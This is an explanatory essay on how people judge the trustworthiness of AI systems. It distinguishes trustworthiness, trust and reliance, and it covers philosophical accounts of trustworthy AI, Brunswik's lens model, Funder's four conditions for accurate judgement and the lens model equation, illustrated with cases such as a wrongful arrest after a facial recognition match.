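# Perceived and Actual Trustworthiness of AI Systems: How People Use Information to Judge Them

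## Trustworthiness, trust and reliance told apart

The actual trustworthiness of an AI system is how well it meets the standards that matter to a particular person for a particular task at a particular time. Its perceived trustworthiness is how well that person believes it meets them. Researchers use the term "trustor" for any person or organization, such as a hospital or police force, that judges a system and may come to depend on it. Trustors cannot observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from information such as a published error rate, an explanation on a screen or a colleague's opinion, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

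Some people reject a system that would have served them well. Lee and See (2004), in their influential review *Trust in automation*, give an example from Zuboff's (1988) field research in paper mills. Some operators rejected the automated controllers, and the mills lost benefits the controllers could have brought.

Other people follow a system when they should not. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio is now suing, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). His complaint alleges that the detective relied on the match alone and that department policy treats a match only as a lead for further investigation. In November 2026 a federal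 judge refused to dismiss the suit. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

An observer of either case sees only what people did. The mill operators may have thought the controllers were inaccurate, or thought they were accurate but disliked them anyway. The detective may have trusted the software greatly or been short of time. Each explanation requires a different remedy, so researchers distinguish the steps between a system's quality and its use.

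### From trustworthiness to reliance

The steps form a chain:

actual trustworthiness → perceived trustworthiness → trust → reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. This willingness carries no risk in itself; risk begins with reliance, which means acting on a system's output for any reason.

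Lee and See define trust a little differently, as the attitude that a system will help achieve the trustor's goals in an uncertain situation. They take from social psychology a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. They warn that treating trust as an intention or a behaviour risks confusing its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. A willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude, but both definitions put a belief before trust and an act after it, which is all the chain requires.

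Any of the links can break. For example, a clinic's software may be accurate at detecting melanoma in photographs of moles, but a doctor who saw it miss an obvious tumour in her first week may go on judging it less trustworthy than it is. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, connect this kind of error with two patterns in earlier research. People tend at first to overestimate automated systems for certain tasks, which is part of automation bias, and they seem to underestimate systems after seeing them fail, which is called algorithm aversion.

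A colleague of hers thinks the software is good but does not want to depend on it, because he is slow to depend on anything. He perceives the software as trustworthy but does not trust it.

Trust and behaviour can diverge in either direction. A doctor who trusts the software may still examine a suspicious mole herself, because missing a cancer would do too much harm. Another who does not trust it may accept its answers when forty patients are waiting. Schlicker and colleagues name high stakes, time pressure and social conformity as reasons for this divergence. Mayer and colleagues had already made the same point about trust between people, noting that an employee may cooperate with a co-worker he does not trust if he knows that a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

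People can rely on a system without having formed any view of it. West Midlands Police in England partly justified a ban on supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv by citing a match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable later told MPs that the error came from using Microsoft's Copilot. He had earlier told them that the force did not use AI, according to the AI Incident Database's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). If he believed that at the time, he was relying on Copilot's output while neither trusting nor distrusting Copilot.

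These distinctions affect what an experiment can establish. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues point out in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) that a study that records only whether people follow an AI's advice measures reliance, not trust. The questionnaire that researchers on human-AI trust use most often, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, does not measure trust alone. Schlicker and colleagues observe that some of its items concern trustworthiness ("The system has integrity"), some concern trust, and one concerns familiarity, although a person can trust a completely unfamiliar system. Researchers have not settled on terms either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these concepts, uses "actual trust" as another name for the system's trustworthiness.

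### Overtrust and undertrust

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system merits, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See use Parasuraman and Riley's terms for the corresponding behaviours. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse is rejecting what it can do. Overtrust need not begin as a misjudgement. Trust that fits a working system becomes overtrust when the system fails, unless the people in charge notice. For example, when the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

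Undertrust differs from distrust, which is the right response to a bad system, although some writers, including Lee and See, use "distrust" for both. Researchers disagree about whether distrust is simply the low end of trust. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 participants, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then filled in the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. A single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers badly. The fit became acceptable only when trust and distrust were treated as separate factors, so a person could in principle score high on both. This evidence is weakened by the wording of the questionnaire, because all seven trust items are positive and all five distrust items are negative, and people may answer the two kinds differently whatever their attitude. Still, a low trust score on its own is poor evidence that someone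 actively distrusts a system.

### What makes a person or a machine trustworthy

Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a specific domain, so a brilliant analyst may deserve trust with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the other party wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so a consistently selfish person lacks it. The parts can vary independently. In their example, an employee looking for a mentor would hesitate to admit mistakes to someone who is skilled and honest but has no particular attachment to the employee. A kind mentor without ability could damage the employee's career.

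Applying this to machines takes some adjustment, because Mayer and colleagues defined trust as applying only to parties the trustor sees as acting with volition. They wrote that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See justify extending trust to machines with evidence that people respond to technology socially, much as they do to human collaborators. They replace the three parts with performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended).

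| In a person | In a machine | Example: facial recognition in police work |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | How often are its matches right? |
| Integrity | Process | Does its method suit a blurred image from a bank camera? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Are the police using it for what its designers intended? |

The last row fits least well because software need not wish anyone well. The good will has to belong to the people behind it, and an operator can take account of their intent only if someone has communicated it. The row is still useful because a tool can perform well and be misused. If a vendor designed a tool to produce leads and a detective treats its output as proof of identity, the detective is using it for something other than its purpose, even if it performs exactly as advertised. Lee and See also draw on research about human relationships to argue that trust tends to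 be stable when it has several of these bases and can be fragile when it depends on only one. An operator who knows only a machine's record has little other reason to trust it if its performance declines.

### The propensity to trust

Two people can hold the same opinion of a system but differ in whether they trust it. This is partly because people differ in trust propensity, their general readiness to trust. Mayer and colleagues treat it as a stable trait that varies with personality, upbringing and culture, and expect it to matter most before the trustor has any information about the other party. People with extremely high trust propensity show blind trust, trusting even in situations where most people would see no grounds for it.

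Schlicker and colleagues suggest picturing a trustor's perception as a circle with three areas: the ways in which the system seems trustworthy, the ways in which it seems untrustworthy, and whatever the trustor is unsure about. Trust begins when the favourable area passes a threshold, and a high propensity to trust lowers that threshold. In a made-up example, two nurses both see a system as 60% favourable, 10% unfavourable and 30% uncertain. The nurse with a threshold of 50% trusts it and the nurse with a threshold of 70% does not, although neither has misread anything. Schlicker and colleagues offer this as an initial idea, and they leave it to experiments to find out how people combine pieces of information into an overall view.

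The findings that Lee and See collected suggest that people with a high propensity to trust are not easier to fool. On Rotter's questionnaire about trust in other people, high scorers were no more gullible than low scorers, and in another study people with a high propensity to trust were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, participants who had scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for those who had scored low. Lee and See's tentative explanation is that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more investigation. There is also reason for caution about the trait itself, because scores on Rotter's questionnaire correlated at only 0.56 with the same people's scores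 seven months later, so a person's propensity to trust may change considerably over time.

### How the question arose

Research on automation first framed the problem as one of matching trust to capability. Lee and See credit the idea partly to a 1987 paper by Muir, but most researchers know it from a diagram in Lee and See's own review, which plots trust against the automation's capability. Trust that matches capability lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

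The diagram does not explain how a person forms a view of the machine. Schlicker and colleagues identify this gap in both founding models, which include the trustor's perception but do not describe how trustors arrive at it from the trustee's actual qualities. They also find it unclear how a degree of trust, which is a state of mind, could match a property of a machine such as accuracy. The first criticism is a little hard on Lee and See, whose fuller model includes a display, information about the automation and a stage at which beliefs form, although that stage alone does not explain what makes the beliefs accurate. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that later researchers have mostly cited Lee and See for their distinctions about matching, not for this model.

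Schlicker and Langer (2021) proposed such an account in a short conference paper, *Towards Warranted Trust*. They drew on psychological research into how people judge one another, including Brunswik's lens model, in which an observer infers a hidden quality from visible signs. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) made a related point about design, urging researchers to separate a model's trustworthiness from the communication of that trustworthiness and to stop assuming "ideal users" who can assess it perfectly. Schlicker and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier account into the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, with fuller definitions and a description of how one person's judgement becomes information for the next. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so the case for the model depends on evidence that other researchers gathered for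 other purposes. The meaning of "actual" trustworthiness remains open to dispute when people hold a system to different standards. Researchers also have no agreed way to quantify actual and perceived trustworthiness so as to compare them, a gap that *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) found in its review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness.

The model's unit is the cue, meaning any piece of information that a trustor can use to judge a system. For a perception to be accurate by more than luck, three conditions have to hold:

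- **Relevance:** the cue must have a strong connection with the system's actual trustworthiness, as performance on the task usually does and the popularity of a brand does not.
- **Availability:** the trustor must be able to get at the cue, which users often cannot do when it concerns the data that went into training the system.
- **Uptake:** the trustor must notice the cue, then interpret it correctly and give it the right weight, steps that Schlicker and colleagues call detection and utilization.

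## Actual trustworthiness and the standards it is judged by

Perceived trustworthiness can be accurate only if there is actual trustworthiness for it to match. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a program for detecting melanoma, for example, is trustworthy because of facts about the program alone or because those facts suit the particular needs of the dermatologist using it.

Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness as the fit between a system's characteristics and one trustor's standards. System characteristics are everything that anyone could in theory know about a system, such as its error rate on a given set of data, its training data, the design of its interface and the company behind it. These facts are the same for everyone. For example, a program's accuracy on a set of photographs is the same whoever uses it, but whether that accuracy is high enough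 depends on the trustor's standards.

### The requirement list

Schlicker and colleagues picture a trustor's standards as a list of requirements with an empty box beside each. Someone with perfect knowledge of the system would tick the requirements it meets and cross out the rest, and the completed list would show its actual trustworthiness. The trustor fills in her own copy from what she knows and leaves a box blank where she is unsure. Her copy is the perceived trustworthiness. A made-up list for the dermatologist might look like this:

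| Requirement | With perfect knowledge | The dermatologist's view |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% accurate on light skin | Met | Met |
| At least 90% accurate on dark skin | Not met | Met |
| Photographs stay inside the hospital | Met | Unsure |

She is wrong about the second requirement. She has made no mistake about the third, but she lacks information that would count in the program's favour.

The same system can be trustworthy for one person and not for another, even if both know everything about it. Suppose a novice and an expert judge a diagnostic system by the same standard, whether it would produce better results than they would themselves. The novice might accept 85% accuracy, while the expert might need 95% because her own judgement is better than the novice's.

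In another of their examples, two patients hold a melanoma classifier to the same standard of 90% accuracy. It is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard for the patient with light skin but not for the patient with dark skin. If two thirds of the test photographs showed light skin, overall accuracy would be 90%, and the developer could truthfully publish a figure that seemed to satisfy both patients.

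Standards depend on people's goals, values and upbringing, and on the laws they live under. People may also believe they share a standard when they do not. For example, two managers can agree that hiring software should be fair, but one means that it should treat everyone equally and the other means that those who contribute more should receive more.

Once a person has a standard for trustworthiness, whether a system meets it is a fact, and the person can be wrong about it. Some definitions blur this point. The international standards body ISO defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues rework this into an attribute that observers assign when a system behaves as they expect. In their example, an observer judges a robot less trustworthy because it pours water with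 awkward movements. If the robot still fills the glass every time, the observer is mistaken. Bisconti and colleagues treat the robot's real capabilities as a separate element, but using one word for both the capabilities and the impression makes the mistake harder to describe.

### Trustworthiness as meeting obligations

Many philosophers regard trustworthiness as a property of the trustee alone. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call it intrinsic and give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but that did not make her trustworthy. The case shows that trustworthiness does not depend on what trustors believe. It could still depend on their standards, since her patients presumably required a qualified doctor and she was not one.

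Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that to be trustworthy is to have a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. The stronger the disposition, the more trustworthy the person or machine, and anything that passes a threshold set by the context counts as trustworthy outright. They are dissatisfied with official lists of what makes AI trustworthy, such as the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group, because a list does not explain why it includes some properties and not others.

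Machines have obligations in a thin sense because they have functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that beats at the wrong rate is malfunctioning, although nobody blames it. An artefact can get its function from what its designers intended it to do, or from something useful that earlier artefacts of its kind did and that explains why the kind still exists. If the two conflict, the second takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting AI designed to crash whenever it encounters a common, simple tumour. It works as designed, but it is less trustworthy than an ordinary detector because cancer detectors exist to find tumours.

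The account can explain why requirements vary between systems. Credit-scoring software should explain its decisions, since a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score. Simion and Kelp think that diagnostic software needs to explain less to patients, because lay people would understand little of the explanation. The account also distinguishes being trustworthy from appearing trustworthy. *Trustworthy AI* (2024), their reply to critics, describes a trustworthy person whom nobody should trust, because a joker has surrounded the person with misleading evidence.

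Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the account extends easily beyond cases like cancer diagnosis. One of his test cases is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. If it did this superbly while spreading conspiracy theories, it would meet all its obligations and so would seem to count as fully trustworthy under the account. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who swiftly carries out a killing his boss ordered. They think moral norms govern how people should use the recommender but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

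This reply is consistent, but it does not help a viewer who wants to know whether she can depend on the recommender for accurate information, because providing that is not part of the system's function. The account's verdict also depends partly on the trustor's interests, although the obligations do not. Simion and Kelp say that the tasks that matter when people call a physician trustworthy may differ between her patients and those with a stake in the hospital.

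### Contracts with users

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define an AI model as trustworthy to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. A contract can concern any useful behaviour in a given context, such as classifying medical samples correctly or not discriminating by race. A model may fulfil some contracts but not others, so Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in AI should specify the contract.

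Even for the familiar contract that a model will be correct, Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and not on its general performance. Suppose a credit-scoring model chooses between two answers and is right for 80% of applicants in one group and 20% in another group of the same size. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can tell when to follow the model.

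A contract is much like one publicly stated item from the requirement list. It has the practical advantage of implying that the developer is obliged to keep it, whereas a user's private standard binds nobody else. However, a contract can require too little. Simion and Kelp make a related objection to the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who holds that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A self-driving car that refused every commitment, including a request to go to City Hall, would never break one, but nobody would call it trustworthy. Similarly, a developer who promises almost nothing can easily keep every promise. Jacovi and colleagues could answer that such a system is trustworthy only to a trivial contract. Users would then need to know which contracts are worth having. For this, Jacovi and colleagues turn to the European guidelines, which are the kind of list that Simion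 and Kelp find unexplained.

### Can a machine be trustworthy at all?

Some philosophers think that all these accounts make a mistake at the start. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out their argument in three steps:

1. Only something with the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations can be trustworthy.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
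3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, an AI system can be reliable or unreliable, but the terms "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" don't apply to it. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, called the idea behind them "conceptual nonsense".

Ordinary reactions give the argument some support. A patient whose doctor misdiagnoses her may feel betrayed and reasonably ask for an apology, but Durán and Pozzi observe that demanding one from a car would be inappropriate. Critics also worry that calling machines trustworthy encourages people to see human qualities in software, or shifts responsibility away from the people who make and use it.

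Zanotti and colleagues reply that people need the term "trustworthy AI" because it covers more than "reliable" does. The European guidelines list seven requirements, including privacy, fairness and accountability. Accuracy falls under only one of them, technical robustness and safety, and "reliable" covers only part of that requirement. Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose two concepts of trust, one for people and one for AI, with a common core. In both cases, the trustor is vulnerable, needs the trustee to be reliable and wants some further assurance. A person's goodwill or moral obligations can provide that assurance, while in AI it comes from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight.

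The reply removes the contradiction, but only by choosing a meaning for a word. A sceptic could accept all these requirements and call the result "reliable, fair and transparent AI". Zanotti and colleagues answer that a wider notion of reliability would lose the connection with risk and vulnerability. That is a reason to prefer their vocabulary, but it does not prove the sceptic wrong. The sceptics' case is not secure either. Pepijn Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, opposes applying the concept of trust to AI but grants that the usual argument faces counterarguments, such as that people already trust animals and institutions.

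Whichever side is right, users can still misjudge AI systems. Even if we speak only of a system's reliability, and not its trustworthiness, users can be wrong about how reliable or fair it is.

### Lowering the standard

On the relative account, a system's actual trustworthiness increases if trustors lower their standards, an awkward consequence that Schlicker and colleagues state themselves. Suppose that a clinic requires a melanoma program to be 90% accurate on every type of skin, finds that it reaches only 80% on dark skin, and cuts the requirement to 75% so that it can buy the program. The program is now trustworthy for the clinic, by definition, although it makes as many errors as before. A manager who had wrongly believed that the program met the clinic's requirement would now be right, without having learned anything.

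Part of the oddity is only verbal. When a fairground lowers the minimum height for a ride, more children are tall enough to ride, though their heights haven't changed. Lowering a standard can also be sensible. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help people who expect machines to be nearly perfect. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would be foolish to reject a program that is right 90% of the time just because it makes mistakes. But a ride's height limit is there to protect children, and a fairground can set it too low. The clinic seems to have made a similar error. If a standard is simply whatever the trustor requires, the relative account gives no grounds for calling the clinic's standard too low.

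Schlicker and colleagues write that standards are not arbitrary. They expect people's standards to overlap, because those standards all relate to a common understanding of trustworthiness. This is a prediction about the standards people will have, and a whole profession might still share one that is too low.

Their example of the novice and the expert suggests a better limit. The novice can accept 85% because she would do worse alone, so her figure follows from her goal and her alternatives. The clinic lowered its figure even though its goal of finding cancers and its alternatives stayed the same. If standards have to serve the trustor's goals, the clinic is mistaken about what it needs, and the program is no more trustworthy than it was. This limit makes the account less relative, since trustors can now be wrong about their own standards. But it fails if the clinic's real goal is to save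 money. Criticizing the clinic would then require a limit that doesn't depend on its goals, such as the law or Simion and Kelp's point that tumour detectors exist to find tumours.

The relative account is right on one point, that the clinic's decision does not change what its patients require. Schlicker and colleagues hold that a system has a separate actual trustworthiness for each trustor, so the program can become trustworthy for the clinic and remain untrustworthy for a patient with dark skin who still wants 90%. Anyone who calls a system trustworthy should therefore say for whom and by what standard. The same applies to certificates, which reflect someone else's standards. Researchers who compare perceived with actual trustworthiness also need to fix the standard first, or they could mistake a lowered standard for better judgement.

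### Measuring something unobservable

Even with a fixed standard, actual trustworthiness cannot be observed directly. Schlicker and colleagues call it a latent construct, like the cognitive ability that psychologists infer from test results. Trustworthiness includes ability, which in turn includes accuracy. Even accuracy cannot be observed directly, because it concerns every case the system will handle, and a test contains only some of them.

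Testing a program on a sample of cases can leave uncertainty about its accuracy. If a program classifies 360 of 400 test photographs correctly, its measured accuracy is 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%. A patient who requires 90% accuracy cannot tell from this test whether the program meets her standard. A larger test would narrow the interval, but it would not correct for systematic differences between the test photographs and those of future patients.

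Jacovi and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the use of test data: the data are representative and correctly labelled, conditions do not change much afterwards, and the metric captures the contract. The third assumption is especially hard to meet for fairness, because each formal measure captures a different aspect of it and no system can satisfy them all at once. Demographic parity, for example, requires that different groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, while another measure requires that the system make errors equally often for each group.

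Measured accuracy leaves out other requirements. Zanotti and colleagues note that programs for detecting skin cancer have matched or outperformed doctors in tests, but that some have performed significantly worse on dark skin. A doctor also cannot learn from a high score why the program gave a particular answer, or who is responsible if the answer is wrong. Even if researchers measured each of these separately, they would have no agreed way to combine them into one verdict. They also seldom check the measures they have. Of the 43 papers that *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* reviewed, 34 reported no explicit method of verification or validation, and the other nine worked in controlled settings.

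Researchers can study whether people perceive trustworthiness accurately without giving it a total score. They can choose one requirement and make sure they know how well the system meets it, for example by programming a simulated AI to be wrong in exactly 20% of cases and asking participants to estimate its error rate. They can also change the system and see whether people's trust changes with it. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, then making the model worse or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring trust again. Researchers then need to know only whether the model got better or worse, not how trustworthy it was at first. If trust stays the same, it must be caused by something other than the model's trustworthiness, perhaps an attractive interface. However, people whose trust falls when the model gets worse may still trust it far too much, and an experiment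 that changes only accuracy cannot show whether they would notice a loss of privacy.

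## Why a trustworthy system can be misjudged

A developer who has made a system trustworthy might expect people to recognize that it is. The argument against this expectation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot observe a system's trustworthiness directly.
2. They infer it from cues.
3. The cues that reach them may not settle the matter.
4. People may miss some of those cues or give them the wrong weight.
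5. Therefore, a system's trustworthiness is not enough to ensure that people see it accurately.

Schlicker and colleagues accept all four premises. The conclusion is modest, because good systems tend to produce good results, which users often see. The argument does not establish how common misjudgement is, and it applies equally to bad systems, which can look better than they are.

The first premise is true of accuracy and most other qualities that matter. An exception is whether a melanoma program runs on a doctor's phone, which she can see directly. Some psychologists would limit the premise further. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) note in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that James Gibson thought people perceive objects directly. His view is plausible for a walker who sees that a ditch is narrow enough to jump, but it is hard to extend to a program's error rate on future patients.

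### Habit and inference

The second premise is more vulnerable, because much trust seems to involve no inference. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust in which a person relies on something and stops asking whether it will fail, as a climber does when trusting a rope. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes also relies on the ground, but she does not trust it in this sense, because she examines it before each step. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, uses Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe an even more basic trust, which comes before a person can form justified beliefs. People have it towards their own senses, objects and other people.

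Habits of this kind may form around AI. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a paper about students, proposes that people who repeatedly hand problems to generative AI start to do so automatically, before thinking about the problem. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports their finding that faulty advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. Consulting the AI still made people more confident, even when its recommendations led them to wrong answers.

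One reply is that a habit of trust can begin with an inference. Nguyen accepts that people can come to trust something unquestioningly after deliberating about it, and that they can later question that trust. The climber may have inspected the rope when he bought it and not thought about it since. He still relies on that earlier judgement, which may be out of date if the rope has worn. Coliva's account of basic trust also allows for people to make inferences about a particular product, because adults encounter a new AI system long after they have learned to trust their eyes.

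Another reply is that people can make inferences without noticing. Schlicker and colleagues write that trustors look for and interpret cues "consciously or unconsciously". Liao and Sundar describe mental shortcuts of this sort, such as trusting a website because many other users have endorsed it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) gives this reply some support. In a trial of an AI system for reviewing research literature, 22 of 63 participants gave a 4 or 5 when rating whether they trusted its summaries without further checking. They had used the system only briefly, so habit can hardly explain their trust. They may have responded to its fluent and confident output, or they may already have had a favourable attitude to AI in general. The trial could not separate these explanations.

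Allowing inferences to be unconscious makes the second premise easier to defend but harder to test, because if every influence on trust counts as an inference, no evidence could refute the premise. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a cue and checking whether people's perceptions change. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a brief rationale. People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more kinds of things, but neither the number of functions nor the rationale had a reliable effect on any other outcome. This result is compatible with inference. The number of functions is weak evidence of how well an assistant performs them, so participants may have been right to draw no further conclusion.

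Some people use AI without thinking it trustworthy. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. An American medical student kept using a chatbot after it invented a key figure in its investment advice. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Many participants felt that AI made them more capable, and that this outweighed its mistakes. The researchers conclude that traditional trust-based models cannot fully explain how people use chatbots.

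The study's evidence is more relevant to the link between perception and use than to the second premise. Sal thought the chatbot was unreliable but used it anyway. The study also recruited only daily chatbot users, so it could not include anyone who had stopped using them because of errors.

Some people may still have no reasons, conscious or unconscious, for their view of a system. The argument's conclusion holds for them too, because an opinion that does not depend on any information about a system can be accurate only by luck. The habit objection limits how many people the model describes, but it gives developers no reason to expect users to recognize a good system.

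### The lens model

The third and fourth premises have their origin in research on vision. The psychologist Egon Brunswik wanted to know how people judge the size or distance of an object when they have only the image on the retina and other imperfect signs to go on. He developed an analogy that his colleague Fritz Heider had drawn with a lens. An object gives rise to many signs, much as a lamp sends out rays in all directions, and the observer brings them together again in a single judgement. Later researchers applied the model to other judgements, including doctors' diagnoses and weather forecasts. For AI systems, the arrangement is:

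actual trustworthiness — cues — perceived trustworthiness

Each cue is related more or less strongly to a system's actual trustworthiness. Brunswik called the strength of this relation "ecological validity", and Schlicker and colleagues call it relevance. The trustor also gives each cue more or less weight. Brunswik thought that people who are well adjusted to their environment give the most weight to the most valid cues. He measured accuracy by the correlation between judgements and reality over many cases, because a single correct judgement might be luck.

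According to the model, cues may not show whether a system is trustworthy, because one cause can have several effects and one effect can have several causes. For example, a chatbot may give a fluent answer whether it has the facts right or has made them up. Wolf (2005), in *Brunswik's original lens model*, adds that people can produce cues artificially. Developers can give any system a human-like manner, whatever it can do, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this manner may be unrelated to trustworthiness, even though it often increases trust.

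People can partly make up for weak cues by using several that can stand in for one another. A doctor who cannot find a program's error rate might look at the training data, ask a colleague and try the program on some old cases. Brunswik held that this makes a correct judgement more probable but never certain. He admitted that people are imperfect judges, but he thought unreliable cues were the more basic source of error.

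### Funder's four conditions

The personality psychologist David Funder's 1995 Realistic Accuracy Model divides the process of judging another person's character into four steps. His example in *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* is courage. The table compares it with a made-up case of a doctor judging a melanoma program.

| Condition | A person's courage | A melanoma program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
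| Relevance | She rescues a family from a burning building | A test on patients like the doctor's own gives a good estimate of accuracy |
| Availability | The observer is there to see it | The developer publishes the result |
| Detection | The observer notices the rescue | The doctor finds the result and reads it |
| Utilization | The observer takes it as a sign of courage | The doctor understands the result and gives it more weight than the brand |

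If any one step fails, the observer can judge accurately only by luck. A brave person who never encounters a fire, or who rescues a family from one when nobody is watching, may never gain a reputation for courage.

Schlicker and colleagues adopt all four conditions but slightly change the first, relevance. For Funder, relevance begins with the person doing something that reveals the trait, whereas Schlicker and colleagues apply the term to any cue, whether it comes from the system's behaviour or its manual. Funder's version is still useful for AI. If a program has handled only easy cases, its behaviour has not shown how it would handle hard ones, however closely its users have watched.

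Funder points out that attempts to make people better judges have usually focused on their reasoning, which is only the last step in judging someone. He describes a boss who loses his temper at bad news. The employees start hiding their mistakes, and the boss loses track of how well they are doing. A course in logic would not help, because the information no longer reaches him.

Observers can also agree with each other without being accurate. Blackman and Funder showed people between 5 and 30 minutes of video and asked them to describe the personality of someone in it. The correlation between different observers' descriptions was 0.24 after 5 minutes and 0.26 after 30, which was not a significant change. The correlation with the person's self-description rose significantly, from 0.21 to 0.27. Funder attributes the agreement in first impressions to stereotypes that observers share. Users of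 a chatbot could likewise agree that it is reliable because its fluent writing impressed them all.

Research on personality suggests that the accuracy of a judgement may depend more on the person being judged than on the judge. In a study with 380 participants, Human and Biesanz found that people varied far more in how accurately others could judge them than in how accurately they judged others. The easiest people to judge behave consistently. If the same held for AI, making systems more consistent might improve users' judgements more than training users would. But the finding may not apply to AI, because almost everyone has long experience of judging people, whereas users of AI range from novices to engineers.

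### The lens model equation

An inaccurate judgement does not show which step went wrong. In 1955 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond published an analysis of how ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. Kaufmann and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.47 between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. Inkblots may be a poor guide to IQ, or the clinicians may have used them badly.

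The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, separates these possibilities. Suppose that a doctor rates many melanoma programs after looking at the same set of cues for each. Researchers know how accurate each program really is and treat accuracy as the one requirement that matters. They fit two linear formulas, each of which multiplies every cue by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One formula predicts the programs' actual accuracy from the cues, and the other predicts the doctor's ratings. The equation is then:

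r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- **r** is the correlation between the doctor's ratings and the programs' actual accuracy. It measures how good her judgement is.
- **Re** is the correlation between actual accuracy and the first formula's predictions. It measures how much the cues reveal (the "e" stands for environment).
- **Rs** is the correlation between the doctor's ratings and the second formula's predictions. It measures how consistently she applies her own weights (the "s" stands for subject).
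- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures how well her weights match the weights that the cues deserve.
- **C** is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas, meaning whatever each of them fails to predict.

The equation comes from splitting both the ratings and the actual accuracies into a part the cues predict and a part left over. If researchers scale both sets of numbers to a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the leftover parts have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Neither leftover part correlates with any linear combination of the cues, so r has only two components, one from the predicted parts varying together and one from the leftover parts varying together.

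If the leftover parts are unrelated, C is 0 and the equation reduces to r = G·Re·Rs. Suppose two doctors are equally consistent, with Rs at 0.9. One has good information but weighs it badly, perhaps because she gives too much weight to a famous brand. The other weighs the available information perfectly, but the developers have withheld the most informative cue.

| Situation | G | Re | Rs | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
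| Good cues, badly weighed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
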